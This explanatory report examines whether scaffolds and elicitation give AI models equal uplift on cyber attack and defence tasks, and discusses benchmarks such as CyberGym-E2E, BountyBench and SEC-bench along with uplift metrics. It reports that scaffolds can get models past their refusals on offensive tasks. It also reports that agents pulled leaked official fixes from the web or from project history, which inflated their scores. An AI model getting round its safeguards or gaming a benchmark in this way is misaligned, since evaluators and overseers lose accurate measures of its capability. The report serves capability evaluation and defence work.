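# Do scaffolding and elicitation help cyber attackers and defenders equally?

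## Scaffolds, elicitation and uplift: what the terms mean

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an outsider could use to make the software do something its owners do not want, such as handing over data. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants, can now find such flaws, write attacks that use them and write the repairs. How well a model does these tasks depends partly on the software around it, called a scaffold or harness. A model usually does more with a terminal, a record of its earlier steps and permission to try again than when it has to answer in one go. Elicitation is the wider effort to draw out what a model can do.

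Attackers and defenders can both build scaffolds. Whether they gain equally from them matters most to a developer deciding whether to release a model, because that decision usually rests on pre-release tests. If the testers tried little more than the bare model, they may underrate what attackers will get out of it a few months later. They may also underrate its value to defenders, and a developer who withholds the model because of such a test keeps it from people who would have used it to fix security flaws. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second International AI Safety Report, note that outside groups have reportedly used scaffolds to get more cyber capability out of some models than pre-release tests had measured. The gap can be wide. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, cites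 research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have.

Rules for developers already take account of this. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the European Union's code of practice for AI requires signatories to test with state-of-the-art elicitation, matched to what potential misusers could manage and to the model's expected use. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's framework, which ties elicitation effort to the resources of the actors in its threat models. An evaluator who follows that second rule learns what an attacker might achieve, but not what a defender might.

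### A scaffold at work

Suppose a calendar program skips 29 February in leap years. The maintainers have written a test that fails until the bug is fixed. A scaffold sends the model the bug report, some standing instructions and a list of the tools it may call.

The model first outputs a request to read the file that handles dates, and the scaffold opens the file and adds its text to the model's next input. The model then acts by replying with a changed line, which the scaffold writes to disk before running the tests. In the observation step, the scaffold passes back the results, which show that the leap-year test now passes but a test for 1900, which was not a leap year, has begun to fail. The scaffold has kept the earlier steps in the model's input, so the model can revise the line and add the missing exception. All the tests pass and the model submits the change. Throughout, the model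 only produces text, while the scaffold opens the files, runs the tests and determines when to stop.

The tests in this example are a verifier, an automatic check of whether an attempt succeeded. A good verifier for a repair has to confirm both that the repair works and that it breaks nothing else. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real programming problems, accepts a solution only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking the others.

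A scaffold can be small. For *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven coding agents and found the same seven parts in nearly all of them: the loop, the connection to the model, tools, memory, safety controls, the coordination of sub-agents, and ways for users to add functions. The smallest agent, Mini-SWE-Agent, has about 100 lines of code, one tool and no sub-agents, yet its reported results on SWE-bench Verified are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times its size. These results come from different models and dates, so they don't rank the scaffolds, but they do show that a working scaffold needs little code. Barbaste and colleagues prefer to use "scaffold" for the structural code and "harness" for the finished product around it, though they concede that most people use the two words interchangeably. An "evaluation harness"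 is different software, which gives tasks to an agent and grades the results.

### Elicitation and uplift

The simplest form of elicitation is the prompt. *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (2026), which compares conventional code scanners with AI agents, includes a control that changed only the instructions of a security-review command. The tool matched 83 of 105 vulnerabilities with its built-in instructions. With the replacement instructions it matched 93, at about two thirds of the cost. This was a single run, but it suggests that a team that adopts a finished product also adopts, perhaps without noticing, someone else's choice of prompt.

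A model can do more with tools such as a command line, a debugger, or a map of which functions call which. A designer can also divide the work among specialised sub-agents, most commonly a planner that splits up the task and executors that carry out the parts. Larger budgets let a model reason for longer or take more steps before the scaffold stops it. Unlike these methods, fine-tuning (light further training) changes the model itself, so it requires either the model's parameters or a developer who offers the service.

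Letting a model attempt a task several times takes hardly any design work. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of tasks on which at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model succeeds three times out of four and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in three tries is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. The chance that all three succeed is 0.75³, or about 42%. Anthropic recommends the first figure where one success is enough and the second where users need the same result every time. The first figure also assumes that someone can tell which attempt worked, which may be the main difficulty without a verifier.

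For scaffolds, uplift is the gain in a model's performance on a task from elicitation, compared with the same model without it. The gain can look different depending on whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio. Risk researchers also speak of "uplift studies", which compare how well people do a task with and without an AI system. The two kinds of uplift can differ. For example, a scaffold might double a model's score but add nothing for an expert who already had a better tool.

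Published scores often don't show how much of a result is due to the scaffold. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult programming tasks, in a standardised scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own product. Both scores used a scaffold, so the gap between Claude Code and the bare model may well be larger. *How good is your harness?* statistically separates the effects of the model and the scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and finds that choosing the best scaffold gains about as much as choosing the best model.

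The model matters too. *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* also ran two models inside DeepSec, an open-source scanner that uses fixed patterns to select suspicious files and then has a model investigate them. Both models received the same files, which contained 56 vulnerabilities. One model matched 37 of them and the other matched 1.

In security, testing a model without a scaffold can also mislead, because the model may refuse a task that an attacker could get done with a scaffold. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and concluded that many offensive agents owe their power to the scaffold, since the underlying model often refuses the same task when asked directly. Some of what looks like a gain in skill is therefore a change in willingness, and an evaluator would want to distinguish the two.

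### The life of a vulnerability

Whether a scaffold helps attackers or defenders depends on which step it helps with. A vulnerability that is eventually repaired can pass through seven steps.

| Step | What happens | Whom it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Someone finds a flaw that nobody has pointed out | Both |
| Proof of concept | An input shows that the flaw is real, for example by crashing the program | Both |
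| Exploit | A working attack uses the flaw to gain something, such as access or data | Attack, and authorised testers |
| Report | The finder tells the people who maintain the software | Defence |
| Triage | The maintainers sort real reports from false ones and urgent from minor | Defence |
| Patch | A code change removes the flaw and keeps the software working | Defence, though a public patch also shows attackers where the flaw was |
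| Deployment | Users install the patched version | Defence |

The order varies. A defender can go straight from a proof of concept to a report without building an exploit. An attacker has no use for anything below the third row, except that a published patch reveals the flaw during the patch gap, the time between a fix becoming public and users installing it. Triage also has a second meaning in security work. Staff who monitor running systems triage alerts, most of which concern suspicious activity rather than newly found flaws.

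Vulnerability discovery is the step most easily miscounted. Shahriar and colleagues list it among the offensive stages because they follow the conventions of penetration testing, in which hired specialists attack a client's systems with permission. That is reasonable for sorting papers, but it would mislead as a measure of who benefits. Every scaffold that made a model better at finding flaws would count as a gain for attackers, including one that a maintainer runs on their own code before releasing it. Bengio and colleagues also point out that the capability that lets an attacker find a flaw quickly lets a defender find and patch it first. If the attacker finds it first, the flaw is a zero-day, which means the software's maker doesn't yet know about it and has had no days to fix it.

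Some evidence suggests that defenders need more help with discovery than with the later steps. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a benchmark that tests agents on the whole process from finding a flaw to patching it, identifies discovery as the main bottleneck. Claude Opus 4.5 was better at patching than GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro, but it scored lower at the patching stage because it did worse at discovery, and agents can only patch the flaws they have found. On a benchmark built like this, a scaffold that improved only discovery would also increase the number of patches.

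Finding flaws therefore counts as a benefit to both attackers and defenders. How each side uses what it finds is a separate question, and it affects the offence-defence balance, which is how hard it is to attack successfully compared with how hard it is to prevent an attack. A defender who finds a flaw still has to report it, patch it and deploy the patch, and a scaffold may do little to help with some of those steps.

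### Small, cheap and open-weight models

Much of the worry about scaffolds concerns models that almost anyone can run. Writers often use "small", "cheap" and "open-weight" interchangeably to describe these models, but a model can have one of these properties without the others.

A small model has few active parameters (the learned numbers it uses for each piece of text it processes) and a low running cost. Inkling 2 Mini, which the American company Thinking Machines Lab released on 20 November 2026, has 26 billion parameters and runs on a Mac with 32 gigabytes of memory (Faisal, 2026, *Thinking Machines Ships Inkling 2 Mini*). Despite its name, the same company's Inkling 2 Small has 594 billion parameters and needs data-centre hardware.

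"Cheap" refers to the price of using a model, normally through its developer's servers. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, costs $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens outside peak hours. A token is a word or part of a word. The model has 552 billion parameters but activates only 8 billion of them for each token it reads, according to *DeepSeek releases DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (Doets, 2026). It could pass for small by its active parameters, but its files take up about 510 gigabytes (Yotta Labs, 2026), too much for an ordinary laptop to hold in memory. A result for a "small" model therefore means little unless the model's size is also given.

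An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Such a model can still be large and expensive. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is open-weight, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active. Willison (2026) gives its price as $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, which is 20 and 25 times DeepSeek's off-peak rates. An open-weight model also isn't necessarily open source. Kimi K3's licence requires some larger service businesses to make a separate agreement before using it commercially, and Willison credits Moonshot AI for avoiding the term "open source".

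A lower price lets an attacker or defender make more attempts on the same budget, and a smaller model is more likely to run on a machine they already own. Open weights let them fine-tune the model and use it without the developer's supervision. Bengio and colleagues point out that attackers with a capable open-weight model can work entirely offline, where no provider can detect the misuse and close their account. Defenders could also use such a model offline to examine confidential code without sending it to another company.

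Elicitation results do not carry over from one kind of model to another either. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) had four models search a production codebase whose vulnerabilities were not public at the time. They compared a minimal prompt with a carefully engineered one that also supplied a map of how the code's functions connect. With the engineered prompt, the severity-weighted yield of findings rose by 86% for Gemma-4-31B, a small open-weight model, by 36% for GLM-5.1, a mid-tier open-weight model, and by 20% for Composer-2.5, a strong low-cost model. It rose by only 2% for GPT-5.5, the frontier model, which is within the variation between runs.

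A likely explanation is that weaker models have more room to improve. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger models built scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini, which raised its score by 0.275 on average over 72 runs. Stronger target models benefited less, since they made fewer errors that a scaffold could correct, and a scaffold could even disrupt what they already got right. If this explanation is right, a model's unaided performance on the task predicts its uplift, and size, price and openness are only rough proxies for that performance.

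Which model gains the most depends on the kind of help. When Galea Curmi and Wilde tested DeepSec's engineered prompt without the map of the code, all four models improved and GLM-5.1 gained the most. Their sample also has only one model of each type. Gemma-4-31B differs from GPT-5.5 in size, price, openness and skill, so it's impossible to tell from these figures which of the four differences produced the 86%.

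## How to compare uplift on the two sides

An evaluator needs at least four success rates to find out whether a scaffold helps attack more than defence. One model attempts an attack task and a defence task in a first scaffold, then attempts both again in a second, on the same vulnerabilities and with the same limits on time and money. The rise in each task's success rate is the uplift for that side. If anything else changes between the runs, its effect gets mixed up with the scaffold's. The first runs usually use a simple scaffold because a bare model can't run a program or test a repair, so the result is the uplift of one scaffold over another.

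The scaffold used as the baseline also has to work properly. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a comparison in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. An evaluator who used the lower score as the baseline would wrongly attribute the gain from fixing the connection to the next scaffold.

Whether to use the same scaffold for attack and defence depends on what the evaluator wants to know. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), recommends always scoring the same way but allows evaluators to adapt prompts when they want to measure a model's best performance. Using one scaffold for both tasks shows what a general-purpose product adds to each. To show what a determined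 attacker and a determined defender could get, the evaluator needs a separate scaffold for each task and has to put equal effort into both. The evaluator also has to tune each separate scaffold on tasks that are not used for the final score. The guide describes tuning and scoring on the same tasks as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

### Level and uplift

Agents are currently much better at patching than at exploiting. On CyberGym-E2E, which covers the process from finding a flaw to repairing it, Claude Opus 4.6 patched 84.1% of the vulnerabilities when it started with an input that crashed the program. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gave the same model a similar start, with a triggering input and a description of the flaw, and asked for a working exploit. The model succeeded on 15 of 898 vulnerabilities (1.7%), with two hours per task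 and standard protections switched off. Of the 520 vulnerabilities in ordinary user programs, many drawn from the same source as CyberGym-E2E's, it exploited 12. Both evaluations ran the model in Claude Code.

This is a difference in level. It doesn't measure uplift, because each figure comes from only one scaffold. Suppose a new scaffold raised exploitation from 2% to 10% and left patching at 84%. Agents would still be far better at patching, although the scaffold had helped only the attacker. A large uplift on one side therefore doesn't mean that side is ahead.

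### Four ways to measure a gain

Let p₀ be the success rate with the first scaffold and p₁ the success rate with the second. The table applies four common measures of the gain to two invented cases.

| Measure | Formula | From 10% to 20% | From 80% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in percentage points | p₁ − p₀ | 10 | 10 |
| Ratio of success rates | p₁ ÷ p₀ | 2.00 | 1.13 |
| Odds ratio | [p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)] ÷ [p₀ ÷ (1 − p₀)] | 2.25 | 2.25 |
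| Share of failures removed | (p₁ − p₀) ÷ (1 − p₀) | 11% | 50% |

The gain in percentage points gives the number of extra successes per hundred tasks. The ratio of success rates matters more to someone who pays for every attempt and needs only one success, because doubling the success rate halves the expected number of attempts. The share of failures removed is more useful to someone who has to deal with every item on a list, because it shows how much of the unfinished work the new scaffold clears, net of any tasks that only the old one solved. The odds ratio compares successes per failure before and after the change. It has the least obvious practical meaning of the four, but it doesn't depend on whether one counts successes or failures.

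Medical statisticians have the same problem when they ask whether a treatment works better for one group than another. In *Disagreement Concerning Effect-Measure Modification*, Shannin and Brumback (2021) give an example in which an exposure raises a risk from 70% to 90% in men and from 20% to 30% in women. The risk rises by more points in men but by a larger ratio in women. They prove that if the ratio of successes and the ratio of failures both show a larger effect in the same group, the difference in points and the odds ratio will too. For rates drawn at random, the two ratios conflict one time in six. They advise reporting the underlying rates wherever possible, so that readers can work out whichever measure they need.

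*The Differential Geometry of Homogeneity Spaces Across Effect Scales* (2015) adds a theoretical reason to be wary of relying on points alone. It argues that differences in points vary more between groups than ratios or odds ratios do, so they are less likely to carry over to a new group. A gain of nine points on one collection of vulnerabilities may therefore poorly predict the gain on another with a different starting rate.

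The choice of measure already affects how published AI results compare. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), submitting repeated answers raised models' scores by 14.4 points on SWE-Bench Pro and 14.2 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark. As a ratio, the HealthBench gain is larger, at 1.40 against 1.27. The 86% improvement for Gemma-4-31B in the previous section is also a ratio, and a weak model can easily have the largest ratio because its starting score is low.

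### CyberGym-E2E

CyberGym-E2E (June 2026) comes close to the comparison described above, at least for finding and patching flaws. It contains 920 real vulnerabilities from 139 open-source projects, mostly written in C and C++. All are memory-safety flaws, which let a program read or write memory it should not. The benchmark's designers chose this type partly because a sanitizer, a checking tool built into the program, reliably crashes it when such a flaw is triggered.

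There are two settings. In the patch-only setting, the agent receives a crashing input and a log that shows where the program failed, and has to write a repair. In the end-to-end setting it receives only the code and the tools to build it. An automatic check then takes its work through four stages:

1. The agent's own input crashes the original program.
2. The agent's patch stops that crash.
3. The patched program still passes its existing tests.
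4. The patch also stops the crash from the vulnerability already on record.

An agent that passes the first three stages completes the full chain. The fourth stage is only diagnostic, because an agent that finds and repairs a different flaw also succeeds. Each run could last up to 90 minutes and cost up to $10. The agents could not edit the test files. The first five rows below come from an initial set of 615 tasks and the rest from all 920. All figures are percentages, and the end-to-end stages are cumulative.

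| Model and scaffold | Crash found | Crash stopped | Tests pass | Recorded flaw fixed | Patch-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code | 24.9 | 21.9 | 19.2 | 7.6 | 82.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Code | 18.1 | 12.1 | 10.6 | 3.4 | 77.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenHands | 9.3 | 7.2 | 5.4 | 2.3 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, Codex | 30.2 | 22.0 | 20.7 | 6.5 | 58.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini CLI | 29.6 | 23.6 | 22.6 | 5.0 | 77.6 |
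| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 39.7 | 39.5 | 37.9 | 15.7 | 84.1 |
| GPT-5.4, Codex | 67.9 | 66.2 | 65.9 | 22.2 | 87.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 47.4 | 44.3 | 43.8 | 20.5 | 83.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code, no spending cap | 66.3 | 65.0 | 62.6 | 26.2 | 85.8 |

Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran in two scaffolds, OpenHands, which is open source, and Claude Code. Its results give the following uplifts.

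| Measure | Patch-only (68.9% to 77.4%) | Crash found (9.3% to 18.1%) | Full chain (5.4% to 10.6%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in points | 8.5 | 8.8 | 5.2 |
| Ratio | 1.12 | 1.95 | 1.96 |
| Odds ratio | 1.55 | 2.16 | 2.08 |
| Share of failures removed | 27% | 10% | 5% |

Measured in points, Claude Code helped patching and discovery almost equally. It helped discovery more by the ratio and the odds ratio, but patching more by the share of failures removed. Chance does not obviously explain this conflict. In a rough calculation that treats the runs as independent samples, the differences in the ratio and in the share of failures removed are both larger than chance would normally produce. The difference in odds ratios is within the range of chance, as is the 0.3-point difference between the two gains, which has a margin of error of about six points either way.

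Which task gained more depends on the measure. Someone searching for flaws on a fixed budget would find nearly twice as many with Claude Code. A maintainer with a hundred known crashes to repair would have about 23 left instead of 31. A claim that uplift is equal or unequal should state which measure it uses.

In the full chain, Sonnet 4.5 repaired 58.1% of the crashes it found in OpenHands and 58.6% in Claude Code, so nearly all the improvement came from finding more crashes. This seems to conflict with the patch-only result, where the same change of scaffold clearly helped. But the agents found only about 57 crashes in OpenHands and 111 in Claude Code, so a moderate improvement in patching could have gone unnoticed. The two sets of crashes also differed, and those found only in Claude Code may have been harder to repair.

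Cost may explain part of the uplift. OpenHands tends to read entire files into the model's input, while Claude Code searches for the relevant lines and keeps a to-do list. With OpenHands, the model filled its context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) much faster, and runs cost more and succeeded less often. Under a $10 limit, a cheaper scaffold can explore more code, so the comparison reflects the scaffold's cost as well as any improvement in the model's work. The benchmark's designers did not publish results for OpenHands at higher budgets, which would show whether it catches up.

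These results are limited in two ways as a comparison of attack and defence. First, a triggered crash is not a working exploit. Wang and colleagues describe a vulnerability as "not yet an attack", and their low success rates show how much work it can take to turn one into the other. CyberGym-E2E compares discovery, which both sides need, with patching, which serves defence, so a larger gain in discovery helps defenders as well as attackers. Second, all the models are commercial ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so the results don't show what either scaffold would do for a model small enough to run on a laptop.

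A comparison of two scaffolds on one model also may not generalize. Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent on ordinary programming tasks, and no scaffold led consistently. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points, apparently because it did not continue replies that had reached the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) compares six scaffolds on three benchmarks and concludes that a scaffold's value depends on both the model and the task. For Claude, GPT, GLM and DeepSeek models, the best scaffold changed from one benchmark to another. Sonnet 4.5 has also shown a much wider gap between scaffolds elsewhere. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* reports that it scored 68% in one scaffold and 34% in another on a small version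 of SWE-bench Verified.

### More money and a second run

In the last row of the results table, removing the spending cap for Opus 4.6 raised patch-only success from 84.1% to 85.8% and the share of tasks on which the agent found a crash from 39.7% to 66.3%. Here discovery gained more than patching on every measure: 26.6 points against 1.7, a ratio of 1.67 against 1.02, and an odds ratio of 2.99 against 1.14. The extra spending eliminated 44% of the failures in discovery and 11% of those in patching.

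This is probably because the cap had cut off many searches but few repairs. A crash log shows an agent roughly where to look, whereas a search through a large codebase can use up almost any budget. The extra money helped Opus 4.6 considerably in finding flaws, but the model completed a repair for about 95% of the crashes it found with or without the cap.

Not every model benefits from a larger budget. In Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 completed the full chain on 10.4% of tasks with $5 and 10.6% with $10. Opus 4.5, which costs much more per token, completed only 0.4% with $1, compared with Sonnet's 2.0%, but 19.2% with $10 and 34.1% with no cap. More time also helped Sonnet less than the other models. Between 30 and 90 minutes, Sonnet 4.5 rose only from 9.6% to 10.6%, while uncapped Opus 4.5 rose from 13.9% to 34.1%, GPT-5.2-Codex from 8.3% to 20.7% and Gemini 3 Pro from 12.5% to 22.6%.

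The designers also gave two models a second attempt at the tasks they had failed, starting with a summary of the first attempt and an explanation of why the automatic check had rejected it. Full-chain success rose from 34.1% to 41.2% for uncapped Opus 4.5 and from 10.6% to 15.4% for Sonnet 4.5. The designers credit the feedback, because agents that tried again without guidance mostly repeated their mistakes. They published the gain only for the full chain, so it is unclear how much came from finding more crashes and how much from better patches. This kind of retry also requires a verifier that can explain the failure, which is harder to provide for some tasks than for others.

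### Errors that can pass for unequal uplift

A ceiling effect occurs when a model already solves so many of the tasks that a better scaffold can add little. Opus 4.6 began at 84.1% on patch-only tasks, so it could not have gained 26.6 points there. A high starting rate and a small gain in points are signs of a ceiling, though the scaffold has often still removed a respectable share of the failures. Very low starting rates make ratios erratic. If a scaffold raised Opus 4.6's total on ExploitGym from 15 exploits to 30, the ratio would be 2, but the gain would be only 1.7 points.

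When scores are near the maximum, a stricter test can restore some room to measure uplift. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) pairs 112 past bugs with the tests the original developers wrote when they fixed them. 90.2% of Claude Opus 4.7's patches stopped the crash, but only 60.7% passed the developers' tests. CyberGym-E2E has no such test, and its designers acknowledge that a small fraction of successful patches only add a guard at the point of the crash without fixing the underlying defect. Its patch-only scores therefore probably overstate how close the task is to being solved.

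Unequal hints are harder to notice. Le and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.0 in the same scaffold with and without instructions for building and testing each project. The instructions raised the share of patches that stopped the crash from 72% to 92% for C and C++ projects. The share went from 72.6% to 69.4% for projects in Go, a language with more uniform build tools, but that change is within the noise of a single run. The form of a hint matters too. Showing the agent a crashing input written as Go code raised success from 69.4% to 95.2%. Pointing it to an unreadable binary file made no difference for C and C++, but there the agent already had the build instructions and a crash log and was succeeding 92% of the time.

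An evaluator who included build instructions in the defence task but not in the attack task could mistake the effect of the instructions for an effect of the scaffold. To catch this, the evaluator can list what the agent received in each of the four sets of runs. In CyberGym-E2E, the patching task comes with a crash log and the discovery task does not. This difference makes scores on the two tasks hard to compare, but it affects the uplift comparison less because Sonnet 4.5 received the same hints for each task in both scaffolds.

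Unequal token budgets distort the comparison. McFadyen and colleagues tested ten models on 71 hacking exercises and found that all ten were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. The AI Security Institute reports that models solved about 8% of its narrow cyber tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. If the attack runs had 50 million tokens and the defence runs had one million, some of the apparent uplift for attack would be due to the larger budget. Budgets may be distorting the results if many runs end at the limit or the success rate is still rising there.

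An equal spending cap can also hold back expensive models more than cheaper ones. This happened to Opus 4.5 on CyberGym-E2E, where more than half of its runs hit the $10 cap. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing success rates over a wide range of matched budgets. Applying this to uplift means plotting success rate against budget for each scaffold on each task.

Leaked fixes are a particular problem for benchmarks built from old vulnerabilities, because the real fix is usually public. Le and colleagues saw agents find it through web search, in the project's stored history and in a folder that the evaluators had left readable by mistake. In Liu and Han's early runs with web access, 71% of attempts with DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the official fix, and they discarded those runs. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) found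 that leaked project history in SWE-Bench-Pro inflated scores by up to 6.9 points for the affected models.

If agents can find the official fix online, this probably distorts a comparison of attack and defence more than a ranking of models. The fix is the complete answer to a patching task, but an agent asked for an exploit learns from it only where the flaw is. A scaffold with better search tools would also find the fix more often, and the evaluator would record this as uplift for defence. Signs of such a leak include patches that match the official one almost line for line and a sharp fall in scores when the evaluator cuts off the network.

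Models may also remember fixes from their training. CyberGym-E2E checked for this by comparing vulnerabilities disclosed before and after each model's training data ended. Opus 4.5 scored 19.4% on the older vulnerabilities and 18.8% on the newer ones, while GPT-5.2-Codex scored 21.7% and 13.0%. GPT-5.2-Codex's drop is not statistically significant, but it is as large as the uplifts in the Sonnet comparison, so the check doesn't rule out a meaningful effect from memorization for that model.

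Small samples can produce an apparent difference in uplift or hide a real one. When Liu and Han reran 45 hard tasks without changing anything, the outcome changed on 13% of tasks at the median, the same share as when they changed the scaffold. They calculate that an evaluator with 45 tasks would detect a 12-point difference between scaffolds only about half the time, while one with 445 tasks would detect a difference of about 5 points four times in five. Stanford CRFM's *BountyBench* (2025), which sets detection, exploitation and patching tasks, covers only 25 systems. In Le and colleagues' C and C++ set, a 20-point change amounts to five bugs.

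Comparing two uplifts takes more data than measuring one, because the comparison includes the error in four success rates instead of two. CyberGym-E2E's 615 tasks are enough to show that Claude Code helped Sonnet 4.5 with both discovery and patching, but too few to establish that the two gains were equal in percentage points. The results are consistent with a true difference of five points in either direction.

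## Experiments that test the same model on attack and defence

Most benchmarks for security agents cover only one side. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) criticises evaluations for focusing largely on offence, but itself tests only whether agents can find and repair flaws. Only three benchmarks appear to have published results for the same or nearly the same model, in more than one scaffold, on both patching and a task that attackers also need: *CyberGym-E2E*, with a single pair of scaffolds for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and BountyBench and SEC-bench, both from 2025. Of the three, only BountyBench requires working exploits.

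### BountyBench

Stanford CRFM released BountyBench in May 2025. It covers 25 open-source systems and 40 vulnerabilities for which someone had earned a bug bounty, the reward that some organisations pay for reporting or fixing a flaw. The awards ranged from $10 to $30,485. Each vulnerability comes with three tasks:

- **Detect.** The agent gets the code and the running system, and has to find a flaw and demonstrate it.
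- **Exploit.** The agent also gets the details of one flaw, and has to write an attack that works on the vulnerable version and fails on the repaired one.
- **Patch.** The agent gets the details of the flaw and has to change the code so that a reference attack fails while the software's tests and health checks still pass.

One of the systems, Lunary, let users delete projects that belonged to other organisations. An agent fixed this flaw by adding a condition to one line, so that the program deletes a project only if it belongs to the user's organisation.

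The agent receives the whole bug report, which makes the exploit task easier. Stanford CRFM compares the task to how an organisation confirms that a reported flaw is real. This may partly explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited up to 67.5% of the flaws here, while the much newer Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1.7% on ExploitGym.

Eight agents each had up to three attempts at each task. Five used the same custom scaffold, in which the model works only through shell commands. The other three used commercial coding tools, either Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI. Two models, OpenAI's o3 at its high reasoning setting and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, appear in both groups. The figures are the percentage of tasks that each agent solved at least once.

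| Model and scaffold | Detect | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-high, custom shell agent | 0.0 | 37.5 | 35.0 |
| o3-high, Codex CLI | 12.5 | 47.5 | 90.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking, custom shell agent | 5.0 | 67.5 | 60.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Code | 5.0 | 57.5 | 87.5 |

For o3, Codex CLI added 10 points to exploitation and 55 to patching. It removed 16% of exploitation failures and 85% of patching failures, and patching also gained more by ratio and odds ratio. For Claude, exploitation fell by 10 points and patching rose by 27.5. Patching did better for both models whichever measure is used, whereas the result of the CyberGym-E2E comparison depends on the measure.

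The value of the patched flaws also rose, from $3,216 to $14,152 for o3. For Claude it rose only from $11,285 to $13,862, because the custom agent had already patched most of the expensive flaws.

Each of the 40 tasks is worth 2.5 points, so o3 gained four tasks in exploitation and Claude lost four, changes that chance could easily have produced. In patching, o3 gained 22 tasks and Claude gained 11. In a rough calculation that treats the runs as independent samples, the gap between the patching uplift and the exploitation uplift is larger than chance would normally produce for both models.

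Stanford CRFM suggests that the commercial products did better at patching because they are designed for coding and have special tools for reading and editing files. It adds that these tools don't necessarily help with exploits and may needlessly complicate the work. The results for all eight agents fit the first suggestion. The three that used coding tools patched between 87.5% and 90% of the flaws, and the five custom agents patched between 35% and 60%. The idea that coding tools hinder exploitation is less well supported, since o3 did slightly better with them and Claude slightly worse.

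However, the two Claude agents differed in more than their scaffolds. The custom agent ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet in thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before it acts, and Claude Code ran it without that mode. Losing thinking mode could explain the four lost exploits. It probably didn't help patching, so the scaffold may have contributed more than 27.5 points to patching. The o3 comparison doesn't have this problem.

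Token limits are harder to rule out as an explanation for the patching uplift. The custom agents could make at most 50 calls to the model, with 8,192 tokens of input and 8,192 of output. That leaves very little room for the code being patched, the results of earlier commands and an unfinished patch. If patching needs more tokens than exploitation, some of the patching uplift came from escaping a tight limit, and a plain shell agent with a higher limit might have achieved much of it without coding tools. Rerunning the custom agent with a higher limit would test this.

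With o3, Codex CLI also refused more often than the custom agent (14.1% of the time versus 0.37%), possibly because its built-in instructions require the model to be safe. Refusals probably reduced exploitation more than patching. If Codex CLI refused detection and exploitation tasks equally often and never refused patching tasks, it refused about a fifth of the exploit attempts. Without refusals, which a developer's access programme for approved users might reduce, it might then have exploited about 60% of the flaws. The gain in exploitation would be 23 points, still less than half the gain in patching. Claude refused nothing in either scaffold, so refusals can't explain its results.

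BountyBench is therefore decent evidence that general-purpose coding products helped these two models much more with patching than with exploitation. It is weak evidence about what attackers could gain, because nobody put as much effort into a scaffold for exploitation as Anthropic and OpenAI had put into their scaffolds for programming. The models are also old, and a current model working in a plain shell would probably patch far more than 35% of the flaws, which would leave less room for a coding tool to improve the result.

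### SEC-bench

Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SEC-bench*, varied the scaffold more systematically. Their benchmark contains 200 publicly recorded vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects. In one task the agent receives a description of the flaw and a crash report, and has to produce a proof of concept that triggers the same crash. In the other it receives a description and a working proof of concept, and has to write a patch. Lee and colleagues ran three models in three open-source scaffolds on 80 of the vulnerabilities, with these success rates in per cent:

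| Task and model | Aider | OpenHands | SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of concept, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.2 | 8.8 | 12.5 |
| Proof of concept, GPT-4o | 0.0 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Proof of concept, o3-mini | 1.2 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| Patch, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20.0 | 31.2 | 33.8 |
| Patch, GPT-4o | 11.2 | 15.0 | 26.2 |
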